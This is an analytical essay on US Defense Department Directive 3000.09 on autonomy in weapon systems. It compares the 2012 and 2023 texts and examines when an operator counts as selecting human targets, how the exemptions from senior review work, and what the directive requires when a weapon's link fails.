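# Human targets in US DoD Directive 3000.09: the exemptions from senior review and the operator-selection rule

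## What the directive is and how it sorts weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human input. The department first issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a new version on 25 January 2023. The directive is largely procedural. Some of these weapons can go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing channels, while others also need approval from three of its most senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). Whether a weapon targets people or only equipment helps determine which route it takes.

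### An internal rule and its two versions

A Department of Defense directive is a formal order from the department's leadership to the department itself. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Both versions apply to the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other body within the department. Congress enacted neither, so the department can rewrite or cancel the policy without new legislation. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

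Within the Pentagon, though, a directive carries more weight than advice. Directive 3000.09 belongs to the department's formal series of issuances and assigns duties to named offices. The department's responsible-AI tenets, by contrast, were set out in a 2021 memo. When the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that works for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, four of the ten reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction".

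The directive is easier to replace than a statute. The 2012 text was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current within five years. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026. A search of news coverage up to 2 December 2026 found no new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

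The original directive's stated purposes were to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons, and to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force used against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. When the directive came out, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of possible causes, which includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The 2023 glossary adds a limit to that aim by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

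*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon news story reposted by ASDNews, attributes the 2023 reissue to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. According to the story, the core of the directive stayed the same. The change in structure appears in the rules for senior review. The 2012 version gave one seat to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, while the 2023 version gives it to the research and engineering chief before development and to the acquisition and sustainment chief before fielding. A copy of the story on the site of DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, also mentions clarifying which autonomous weapons need the additional review.

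Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters that the new text "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, since a clearer procedure is also easier to get through. But Horowitz's assurance needs a qualification, because the 2023 list of weapons exempt from senior review is longer than the 2012 list. For instance, certain supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles against attacking equipment are now exempt, but would have needed senior approval under the 2012 wording.

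### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons into classes mainly by who picks the target. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the classes, because the same machine can fall into any of them depending on how its owner uses it.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still track and identify potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself in the last seconds, provided the operator keeps the decision about what to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 as an example. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight paths even after losing the radio link.

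Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. The Israeli Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and stop an engagement. The class is a subset of autonomous weapons, not a midpoint between autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, because the weapon still selects the target even though the operator can halt the attack.

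Because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes the word "intended", classifying a weapon may require knowing how the military means to use it as well as its specifications. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in, which describes a supervised autonomous weapon. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage, and Just Security concludes that users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

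### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon within the directive's scope, whatever its class, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both versions of the directive use this phrase.

The text of the standard does not support the common reading that a person must approve each attack. The standard applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further intervention. If it required a person's consent to every attack, no weapon operating autonomously could meet it, and the senior officials would have nothing to review.

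Much of what the standard requires happens before the weapon is used. The services must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts, train its operators, write doctrine for it, and give it controls that a trained person can understand and use to switch it off. Once in use, the weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame that fits the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator. The 2023 version requires the geographic area to fit those intentions too. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a known area for an hour, with good test data on how it behaves there, could plausibly satisfy the standard without seeing any of the targets.

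How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. Just Security finds no formal or agreed definition, and reports that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile needs different supervision from a drone that loiters over a town for hours. But the vagueness also leaves outsiders without a threshold to cite when arguing that a particular weapon falls short.

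NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as claiming that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". A human "in the loop" usually means someone who must act before the weapon fires, which corresponds roughly to the semi-autonomous class. The official may be right about current practice but is wrong about the directive, which contains a procedure for approving weapons that work without such a person.

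### Which weapons need senior review

Sorting a weapon takes four steps.

1. Check that the directive applies. Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and mines all fall outside it. An anti-personnel mine, which goes off when a person comes near, therefore never enters the sorting.
2. Establish who selects the target. If an operator does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and follows the ordinary acquisition process. Under the 2023 text this holds only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.
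3. If the weapon selects its own targets, compare its intended use with the exemptions. The 2012 version had two for autonomous weapons. One covered human-supervised weapons in local defence, meaning the interception of urgent or massed attacks on crewed bases and platforms, and the other covered non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as some forms of electronic attack. The 2023 version keeps both, in altered wording, and adds the one for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A weapon that fits an exemption follows the ordinary process.
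4. Send every other autonomous weapon to senior review.

Weapons exempt from senior review still go through the ordinary process, which requires testing and a legal review. They must also meet the human-judgment standard, and the people who use them remain bound by the law of war.

A base might want a supervised gun that can fire at a swarm of small drones without waiting for its operator. The local-defence exemption covers this gun under both versions of the directive. If the gun is also meant to select and shoot people rushing the fence, the exemption no longer applies and the project goes to senior review.

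Neither version of the directive bars senior officials from approving a weapon that selects human targets. Readers often misread the 2012 wording, under which supervised weapons "may be used to select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans", as a ban. But that sentence belongs to a list of weapons that follow ordinary approval, and the next paragraph provides for senior approval of weapons outside the list. The exclusion of human targets therefore determines who must approve the weapon. The review criteria in both versions contain no separate bar on attacking people.

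Just Security reads the directive more restrictively, saying it does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no reports of such a deployment but notes that the department has never directly said there are none. The directive's text supports a narrower claim, that nobody may field such a weapon without senior approval or a waiver.

The operator-selection rule, by contrast, is part of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and treats people the same as radars, tanks and ships. A missile that homes in on a person whom an operator has selected needs no senior review, and neither does one that homes in on a selected tank. It is harder to say what counts as selecting, but the answer matters because it can put two weapons that kill the same people in different categories.

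The exclusion of human targets applies even to non-lethal weapons, because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment. An autonomous system that jams a vehicle's electronics can qualify, but one that selects people and drives them back with a painful, non-lethal beam cannot. The 2012 glossary lists personnel among the possible objects of electronic attack, so without the restriction to materiel, the exemption could cover electronic attacks on people.

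### The wording side by side

In May 2017 the Department of Defense issued Change 1 to *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), calling it an administrative update of organisational titles and references. The change also removed the expiry clause but left the exemptions as they were, so the 2012 column below applies up to January 2023.

| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Local-defence exemption | "select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "select and engage materiel targets for local defense" |
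| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | "select and engage materiel targets for defending" them |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | "against materiel targets" | "against materiel targets" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Engages only targets "selected by a human operator" | Engages only targets "selected by an operator" |
| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets"; a "general class of targets" does not count |
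| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
| Unintended engagement | "damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target | Force "against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" to target |

The most important change is in the first row. The 2012 exemption covered every kind of target except humans, whereas the 2023 exemption covers only materiel. Under both versions, a gun that fires at a person on foot is subject to senior review. The two versions can give different results when people are inside or beside the equipment under attack.

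The newer text omits "human" before "operator", but the glossaries in both versions define an operator as a person, so software that picks a target still does not count as the operator.

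## Testing whether an operator has selected the people to be attacked

A weapon that attacks people avoids senior review if an operator has selected them. The test for selection is set out in one sentence of the directive's glossary, two entries beneath it and, since 2023, a definition of "specific target group". The examples in these passages are missiles, aircraft, tanks and ships, so anyone classifying a weapon that attacks a gunman or a squad has to reason by analogy.

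### The definition clause by clause

The 2023 directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The phrase "intended to only engage" makes a weapon's class depend on its purpose. A semi-autonomous missile that malfunctions and kills a bystander is still semi-autonomous, because nobody meant it to do that. The clause doesn't specify whose intention counts, but other rules tie the class to the documented purpose. Under the 2023 text, acquisition guidance must require officials to document that a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a specialised field, must then use the weapon in line with its approval, and they need specific approval for any use outside the exempt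 categories.

A weapon can be used in ways that differ from its intended purpose, as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone reportedly was. Just Security reports that STM, the drone's maker, says a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. In Libya's civil war, however, forces reportedly used the drone to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had worked as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes. The directive does not govern Turkish or Libyan forces, but under its definitions the drone would be semi-autonomous as STM describes it and autonomous as it was reportedly used. An American commander who used a drone that way after the department had approved it as semi-autonomous would breach the directive.

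The term "individual targets" is easy to apply when the operator can see the person on a screen. It is harder to apply when the operator supplies a photograph of a named man and the weapon searches a town for his face. The operator has chosen a specific man but has never seen the person the weapon finds, and software matches that person to the photograph. The definition seems to allow this, since it lets the machine identify potential targets and does not require the operator to see them. If the match were false, the weapon would kill someone nobody had selected. This would be an unintended engagement, but it would not change the weapon's classification.

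Selection also concerns only the target, though the attack may kill other people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, pointed out in a 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva that an attack on a generator may kill dialysis patients. If an operator selected the generator, the weapon is semi-autonomous even though nobody selected the patients.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, noted in its comparison of the two versions that "selected by an operator" still requires a person under the 2023 text. The directive defines an operator more narrowly than everyday usage does, as someone who "operates a platform or weapon system". On a strict reading, an analyst who adds a man's name to a target list is not an operator, so someone at the controls has to adopt the analyst's choice.

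### What the software may do before and after the choice

The glossary lists functions that a machine can perform without making the weapon autonomous. Applied to a small armed drone over a village where gunmen have fired on a patrol, the list allows a good deal:

1. The drone searches the streets and detects people.
2. It tracks them as they move.
3. It identifies potential targets, for example by separating people who seem to carry rifles from people who do not.
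4. It cues those potential targets to the operator, on a screen.
5. After the operator has selected two of them, it puts the two in order.
6. It times the shot.
7. It steers itself into the target.

The operator's decision falls between steps 4 and 5. All the other steps are permissible "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select" the targets. The 2012 text has "human control" instead of "operator control". The list is open-ended in both versions, so a developer can add other functions as long as a person still selects the targets.

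The ranking function covers only "selected" targets. The directive's list does not mention a drone ranking suspects by how likely each is to be the gunman before the operator has chosen any of them. The list's open-ended wording probably permits this, but such a ranking influences the operator's choice in a way that a plain video feed does not, and an operator in a hurry may take the first entry.

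Semi-autonomous weapons can leave very different amounts of work to people. The Switchblade 600 is an American drone that dives into its target. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions until the final dive, when the onboard guidance could pursue the selected target even if the data link failed. With the village drone, the operator makes one choice and the machine does nearly everything else. The directive classes both weapons as semi-autonomous and has no intermediate grade to separate them.

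### From "determination" to "identification"

In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". In 2023 it changed the definition to the "identification" of a target "for engagement". A determination is a decision, and an identification may be one too, as when an officer identifies a house for attack. But "identification" also covers image-recognition software labeling an object as a rifle.

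Suppose software outlines a man in red on a screen and recommends an attack, which goes ahead only if the operator presses "accept". Under the 2012 wording, the operator selects the man, because nobody has determined that the weapon is to engage him until the operator presses the button. Under the 2023 wording, one can argue that the software selected him when it drew the outline, because it had then identified an individual target for engagement, and that the operator only approved the selection.

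That argument leads to a result the department is unlikely to have intended. If the software made the selection, the weapon is not semi-autonomous. It is not autonomous either, because an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, and this one cannot engage until the operator presses the button. The weapon would belong to no class, and the 2023 rule on senior review, which covers autonomous weapons, would not apply to it.

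The rest of the 2023 text also supports the older meaning. The list of machine functions separates "identifying potential targets" from selecting them, and the condition attached to the list still refers to a "decision to select". The Pentagon's description of the directive's core as unchanged, in the news story on the DoD ManTech site, also supports that meaning. The new word therefore makes the definition of target selection less clear when read in isolation, but it probably does not change the boundary between the classes.

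The blur could still matter in borderline cases. An operator's only task might be to confirm that the outlined man is carrying a rifle, after which the weapon attacks. That operator has identified something but has not determined that anyone is to be attacked. The 2012 wording would plainly exclude this arrangement. The 2023 wording excludes it only through the phrase "for engagement" and the reference to a decision, so a developer would have slightly more room to defend it.

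The table applies the test to several ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Has an operator selected the person? |
|---|---|
| The operator picks a man from plain video | Yes |
| Software recommends a man, and the weapon waits until the operator accepts | Yes, on the better reading of both versions |
| Software recommends forty men, and the operator accepts the whole list at once | Arguably, since neither version sets a minimum of attention for each target |
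| Software picks a man, and the weapon attacks unless the operator objects within ten seconds | No. The operator can only stop the attack, so the weapon is a supervised autonomous one |
| The operator only confirms what the man is carrying | Probably not |

The fourth arrangement may become more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as humans initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors has not selected the people to be attacked, so a weapon that attacked people under that model would be a supervised autonomous weapon and would need senior review, whatever the doctrine called it.

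A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement could be true even if software proposed every target, as long as a person accepted each proposal. It therefore doesn't imply that a soldier searches the video for the enemy, as some readers may assume.

Just Security discusses "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, including by proposing courses of action to commanders. It finds that such software does not clearly fit any of the directive's classes. If a commander approves a plan that includes attacks on twelve men, the directive's wording does not settle whether an operator has selected them. The answer may depend on whether the person at the weapon's controls chooses the men again or only carries out the plan.

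### When a group of people is specific enough

The 2012 version did not define "specific target group", so developers could argue about its limits. The 2023 definition gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels as examples of a discrete group. It excludes general classes and types, such as a particular model of tank. The aircraft, tanks and vessels are only examples, so a group of people can presumably qualify too.

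Just Security points out that how narrowly an operator must define the group is unclear. It reads the repetition of "particular" as a sign that "any hostile soldier" would be too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. Several descriptions that a soldier might naturally use fall between that and a single person on a screen.

The easiest case is a squad in view. If the operator can see all eight soldiers crossing a field, the squad very likely qualifies, because the soldiers are together and can be counted, like a formation of tanks. They are a discrete group when the operator chooses them, even though people are less likely than tanks to stay together. If the soldiers lie down, scatter or run in among farm workers, the weapon would have to identify the squad's members by their appearance. The squad may also include a medic or a prisoner, whom the law of war protects and whom an operator choosing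 the squad as a unit could overlook. These problems raise serious doubts about whether the attack would be lawful, but they do not affect whether the operator selected a discrete group.

Whether "fighters in this compound" identifies particular people depends on what the operator knows. If the operator has watched eight armed men enter an empty compound, the phrase means those eight, who are as discrete a group as the squad. If the operator has only a report that the enemy uses the buildings, the phrase describes a kind of person at a location, and the weapon would have to determine, room by room, who is a fighter.

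The second case probably fails, because the operator has to select the group, and one who leaves the software to find out who is in it has mostly selected a building. But the text leaves more room for argument here than with the squad. A defender could fairly say that walls mark off a group more clearly than open ground does, and that the definition lets software identify potential targets.

An operator who instructs a weapon to attack "armed men in this area" has not selected the people to be attacked. The weapon selects them, so it is autonomous and requires senior review under the 2023 text. The 2012 text should give the same result, but only through the ordinary meaning of "specific". The argument for the opposite view is that the area contains a definite number of armed men at any moment, and a class with a boundary and a time limit is arguably no longer the "general" class that the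 2023 definition excludes. But every weapon has limited range and endurance, so every class of target has some boundary. If a line on a map were enough, "every tank of this model in the valley" would also qualify, and the exclusion of types would exclude almost nothing.

One practical check, found in neither version of the directive, is whether the weapon may attack another man with a rifle who walks into the area after the operator has made the choice. If it may, the operator chose a description that anyone could come to fit; otherwise, the operator chose a group. To leave the newcomer alone, the weapon has to keep track of the group's original members and cannot simply look for rifles.

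A selected group is difficult to track once it breaks up. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, even within the original area. The article says that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack could bear responsibility if the drones then violated the law of armed conflict.

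The problem is worse with people. Twenty minutes after a squad scatters into a village, a sensor may be unable to distinguish its members from other men of the same age, particularly if they have hidden their weapons. A weapon that attacks anyone who resembles a squad member is again attacking a type of person rather than the people the operator selected.

### Munitions that lock on after launch

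Some homing weapons are launched before they lock on to a target. An operator chooses a target and fires towards the place where it should be. The weapon's seeker, the sensor in its nose, later switches on, looks for something that matches the target and locks on to it. Engineers call this lock-on after launch, and it is useful against targets that are out of sight when the weapon is fired.

Both versions of the directive class a homing munition that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous, even though nobody confirms during the last part of the flight that the seeker has found the right object. This applies only if its users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the selected targets are the only ones in the "acquisition basket", the area in which the seeker can lock on, when the seeker activates. The same entry covers "fire and forget" munitions,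 which need no guidance from the operator after launch.

The condition concerns how people use the weapon. The crew has to ensure that the seeker can find no ship other than the chosen one. The seeker itself does not have to distinguish that ship from another of the same size. It helps to have a recent sighting and an empty stretch of sea, and to activate the seeker late, which usually shrinks the basket.

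When the target is a person, the basket may also contain other people the seeker could lock on to. If these people are spread at random, with an average of *d* per square kilometre, the chance that a basket of *A* square kilometres contains none of them is e^(−*dA*). With invented figures of 0.2 square kilometres for the basket and one such person per square kilometre, the chance is about 82%. With ten per square kilometre, as at the edge of a village, it falls to about 14%.

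Delay enlarges the area to search. A man who walks at 5 kilometres per hour for ten minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 2.2 square kilometres around where the operator last saw him. If the basket has to cover that circle, the chance that he is alone in it is about 11%, even at the lower density.

The directive sets no minimum for this probability. Read literally, "maximize" requires only that the crew do as well as circumstances allow, and near a village even the highest achievable probability may be low. A stricter reading starts from the main clause of the definition, which says the weapon must be *intended* to engage only what the operator selected. It is hard to believe a commander has that intention if the odds are seven to one that the seeker could select someone else. The stricter reading seems better, but it depends on an inference about intention, and outsiders will rarely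 know the probabilities needed to make it.

Neither version of the directive limits this entry to ships and vehicles. A munition that locks on to human shapes could therefore qualify as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics met the condition. They might meet it on open ground minutes after a sighting, but could hardly do so in a town without additional information that singled out the individual.

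### The objection that a nod is enough

A weapon can thus count as semi-autonomous even if it searches for people, singles some of them out, follows them and chooses when to strike, as long as a person has approved the targets. Critics think this makes the category meaningless, because the person may give only cursory approval.

Mark Gubrud made an early version of the objection on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published six days after the first directive came out, Gubrud (2012) wrote that the policy "basically green-lights" lethal and non-lethal semi-autonomous weapons "for all targets", which includes people. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men", and thought it showed at least some sensitivity to the issue of robots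 targeting humans.

Gubrud (2015) went further in a later criticism, made as 118 countries gathered in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots In Plato's Cave*, a Slashdot post by Lasrick, quotes his main argument. If the only criterion is that "a human nominates the target", then even the Terminator, the film robot that hunts a woman to kill her, "might qualify as semi-autonomous". He considered the existing definitions a "distinction without a difference" that technology would overtake. According to the post, he wanted a ban on autonomous hunter-killer weapons, among which he counted the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and the cancelled Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System.

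The directive's text supports the Terminator example. If an operator named the woman, she is an individual target whom an operator selected, and the robot may search for her, identify her and choose when to attack. The directive limits the duration and range of the search only through its general requirement that engagements fit the time frame and, since 2023, the area that the commander and operator intended.

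Defenders of the present line usually reply that weapons have long worked this way. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says that people worried about AI in weapons overlook the "substantial degree of autonomy" in systems already in service. The speaker counts about 40 militaries that have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun whose operator can hand control to an algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. On this view, a definition that treated searching and homing as autonomy would also cover guided missiles that few people regard as killer robots.

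The reply also has a practical side. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive complains in War on the Rocks that myths about US policy have created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomy in weapons. The official recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Someone worried about such barriers has reason to keep the semi-autonomous class wide, since every weapon that leaves it must go to three senior officials for review.

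The argument from precedent works better for missiles than for weapons that search for people. The Phalanx, which fires at incoming missiles, counts as autonomous under the directive, so it shows that autonomous weapons are not new, but not that the semi-autonomous class has the right boundary. Homing missiles are a closer precedent, but a crew that fires one at a warship has usually decided to attack that ship before any software assesses it. With the village drone, the software first identifies a man as a possible target and the operator then responds, often with no information about him except what the software supplies.

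The stronger reply is that other rules govern the quality of the choice. Semi-autonomous weapons must also allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Under the 2023 text, their interfaces are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" and must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel. An operator who sees only a red outline and a button, and has five seconds to respond, is hardly making an informed decision.

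These rules, however, do not affect how a weapon is classified. A semi-autonomous drone with a poor interface breaks the design rules but remains semi-autonomous. If anyone catches the fault, it will be the officials who run the ordinary process. Gubrud is therefore right that an operator's selection can be minimal without triggering senior review, though his critics are also right that such a selection may still violate the directive. Their disagreement is about whether the ordinary process can be trusted to notice the violation.

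A comment under Carpenter's 2012 post, apparently by Gubrud, predicted that the Pentagon would reassure the public by describing weapons that would hold fire if people were present, or "phone home and ask for permission first". A weapon that needs an operator's permission to fire at each person is semi-autonomous. Requiring permission can be a real restraint when the operator has good information and time to refuse, but it can be a formality when forty requests arrive at once.

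### A selected person who surrenders or is wounded

Operator selection protects people in a way that an autonomous weapon does not, because a human has chosen the person, or the group the person belongs to, before the attack. The operator must follow the law of war, so there is an identifiable choice to examine if the attack turns out to be unlawful.

The operator-selection rule covers the moment when the operator chooses a target, but a person's status can change afterwards. The law of war forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, even if the operator had already decided to attack them. Neither version of the directive has a rule about surrender or the wounded, and neither requires the operator or the weapon to check a person's status at the moment of attack.

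Suppose an operator selects a gunman and the drone needs four minutes to reach him. After three minutes, he throws down his rifle and raises his hands, but the drone completes the attack as programmed. It has engaged only a person whom an operator selected, so its behavior fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

Some general rules come close to covering the case. People who operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, so an operator who sees the man surrender and can stop the drone must do so. This helps only if the operator is still watching. The legal review before acquisition must address consistency with the law of war, but the directive leaves reviewers to decide whether to insist that a particular weapon be able to recognise surrender or wait for a final confirmation.

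A third rule requires engagements to fit the commander's and operator's intentions. The 2012 version applied it only to the time frame, and the 2023 version adds the area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The rule reads most naturally as a limit on time, place and conditions, so a strike in the right street four minutes after selection satisfies it, even if the target has since surrendered. One could argue for a more humane reading, in which operators intend to attack fighters only for as long as they fight, so a surrender takes the attack outside the intended constraints.

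The killing is hard to classify even as an unintended engagement, the directive's central concern. The definition covers force against persons whom commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and the operator did intend to target the gunman. The department could answer that the operator intended to attack an armed enemy and not a man with his hands up, but the definition does not tie intention to a person's status. If the killing falls outside the definition, it also falls outside much of what the directive's testing rules are meant to prevent.

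A supervised autonomous weapon must, by definition, let its operator intervene and stop an engagement, but a semi-autonomous weapon need not, since that class explicitly includes fire-and-forget munitions. Interfaces for both classes must give operators clear procedures for deactivating system functions, but this can hardly mean that every missile must be recallable in flight. Someone who surrenders after an operator has selected him may therefore be less likely to be spared than someone who surrenders after a supervised weapon has selected him on its own, if that weapon's operator is paying attention.

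The gap is wider for groups, because the operator may never have looked at each member separately. If one of the eight soldiers in the field drops his rifle while the drone is attacking the others, he still belongs to the group that the operator selected, and the drone may decide the order in which it attacks the members. Unless the drone can recognise surrender, he depends on an operator who is still watching, has a working link, and can call the drone off before it reaches him.

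## Checking what the weapon does when its link fails or its mode changes

Once a drone is in the air, its operator can choose whom it attacks only while a radio or cable link connects them. Terrain, distance, a faulty antenna or an enemy jammer can break that link, so anyone classifying the weapon has to find out what it does when the link is lost. The 2012 directive had a rule about this, but the 2023 directive omits it and makes the outcome depend on whether the weapon has an autonomous mode.

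### The 2012 rule on lost communications

In 2012 the Department of Defense attached a condition to the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Developers had to design weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms", such as armed drones and robotic vehicles, so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and engage anyone or anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

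The rule let a weapon continue an attack its operator had started, so a drone already locked on to a soldier could still strike after losing its link. A drone that was still searching could fly home, land or circle until the link returned, but it could not select a soldier to attack on its own. The rule also covered degraded communications, so it applied when the operator still had a link but saw only a frozen picture.

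Missiles fired from a crewed aircraft probably fell outside the rule, since the 2012 text lists munitions separately from platforms. A loitering munition, which circles like a drone and then dives into its target, is harder to classify. It has no operator on board and may depend on a link while it circles, so the reason for the rule applies to it too.

Under the directive, a weapon that failed the requirement went to senior review instead of being banned. In 2012, that review could cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. An assessor classifying an uncrewed weapon under the 2012 text therefore has to know how it behaves when it cannot communicate with its operator, even if the operator selects the targets.

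### Whether the 2023 wording gives the same protection

In 2023 the Department of Defense exempted semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous. This condition applies to crewed vehicles and ordinary missiles as well as drones, so it covers more weapons than the old rule did, but it does not mention communications.

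The drafters may have considered the old sentence redundant, and there is a good argument that it was. Suppose a developer programs a drone to look for new targets whenever it loses its link. The drone can then select and engage people without further intervention by an operator, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Because the developer programmed this response, it is also an intended mode of operation. The drone therefore needs senior review under the 2023 text, as it did under the 2012 text.

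The argument is weaker for a drone that attacks new people after losing its link when nobody planned for it to do so. For example, a drone might send each proposed target to its operator and wait for a yes or no, while its software keeps the last answer in memory until a new one arrives. If the operator approves one target and a jammer blocks the answer about the next, the drone reads the old approval and attacks a person nobody selected.

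The 2012 rule specified what the weapon must not do when communications failed, so it covered this fault regardless of what the makers intended. The 2023 condition does not cover it, because nobody intended the drone to have an autonomous mode. The drone is formally a semi-autonomous weapon with a fault, so it can go through the ordinary process.

A defender of the new wording could reply that the faulty drone needs review whatever its makers intended, because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and this drone can. But the same reasoning would make any semi-autonomous weapon with a serious bug autonomous, and both the exemptions and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depend on intention. The reply is stronger once officials know about the fault. If tests have shown that the drone attacks unselected people when jammed, a service that fields it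 anyway can hardly claim that it intends the drone to engage only selected targets.

The 2012 text also had a gap. It required senior review for weapons whose *intended use* fell outside the exemptions, so a developer could have argued that an accidental fault did not trigger the review. But the developer would still have broken an explicit design requirement, and a tester could have failed the drone for it.

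Both versions of the directive refer to a tool that can expose such faults, the state transition matrix, which shows how a system can move from one operating state to another. Take an invented drone with four states:

1. searching under the operator's control
2. link lost
3. searching alone
4. attacking a person whom the software picked

Let *M* be a matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if the drone can move directly from state *i* to state *j*, and a 0 otherwise. Even if M₂₄ is 0, the drone can get from a lost link (state 2) to an attack (state 4) in two steps if M₂₃ and M₃₄ are both 1. In that case, the entry in row 2, column 4 of *M*² is positive. The 2012 rule in effect required that no chain of steps lead from state 2 to state 4 while the link was down. Whether the drone meets the 2023 condition depends on whether anyone intended it to have states 3 and 4.

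### What still restrains a jammed weapon

Developers must make weapons robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The 2023 glossary lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the causes of failure. The drone that reuses an old approval would violate this requirement if its developers could reasonably have found the bug.

The 2012 text already had a duty to minimise failures and listed the same two causes, so that duty does not make up for the missing rule. It is also weaker than the old rule, which named a behaviour that the design had to exclude. Minimising failures is a matter of degree, and since 2023 the standard has been "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements.

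A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must break off or get more input. A drone with no link cannot get input, so it has to stop once it reaches those limits. But if it loses its link five minutes into an hour-long mission, while over the right village, it is still within its time and area, and the rule does not clearly require it to stop. A commander could close this gap by ordering that the drone attack only while connected, which would make the link one of the "operational constraints" mentioned in the 2023 text.

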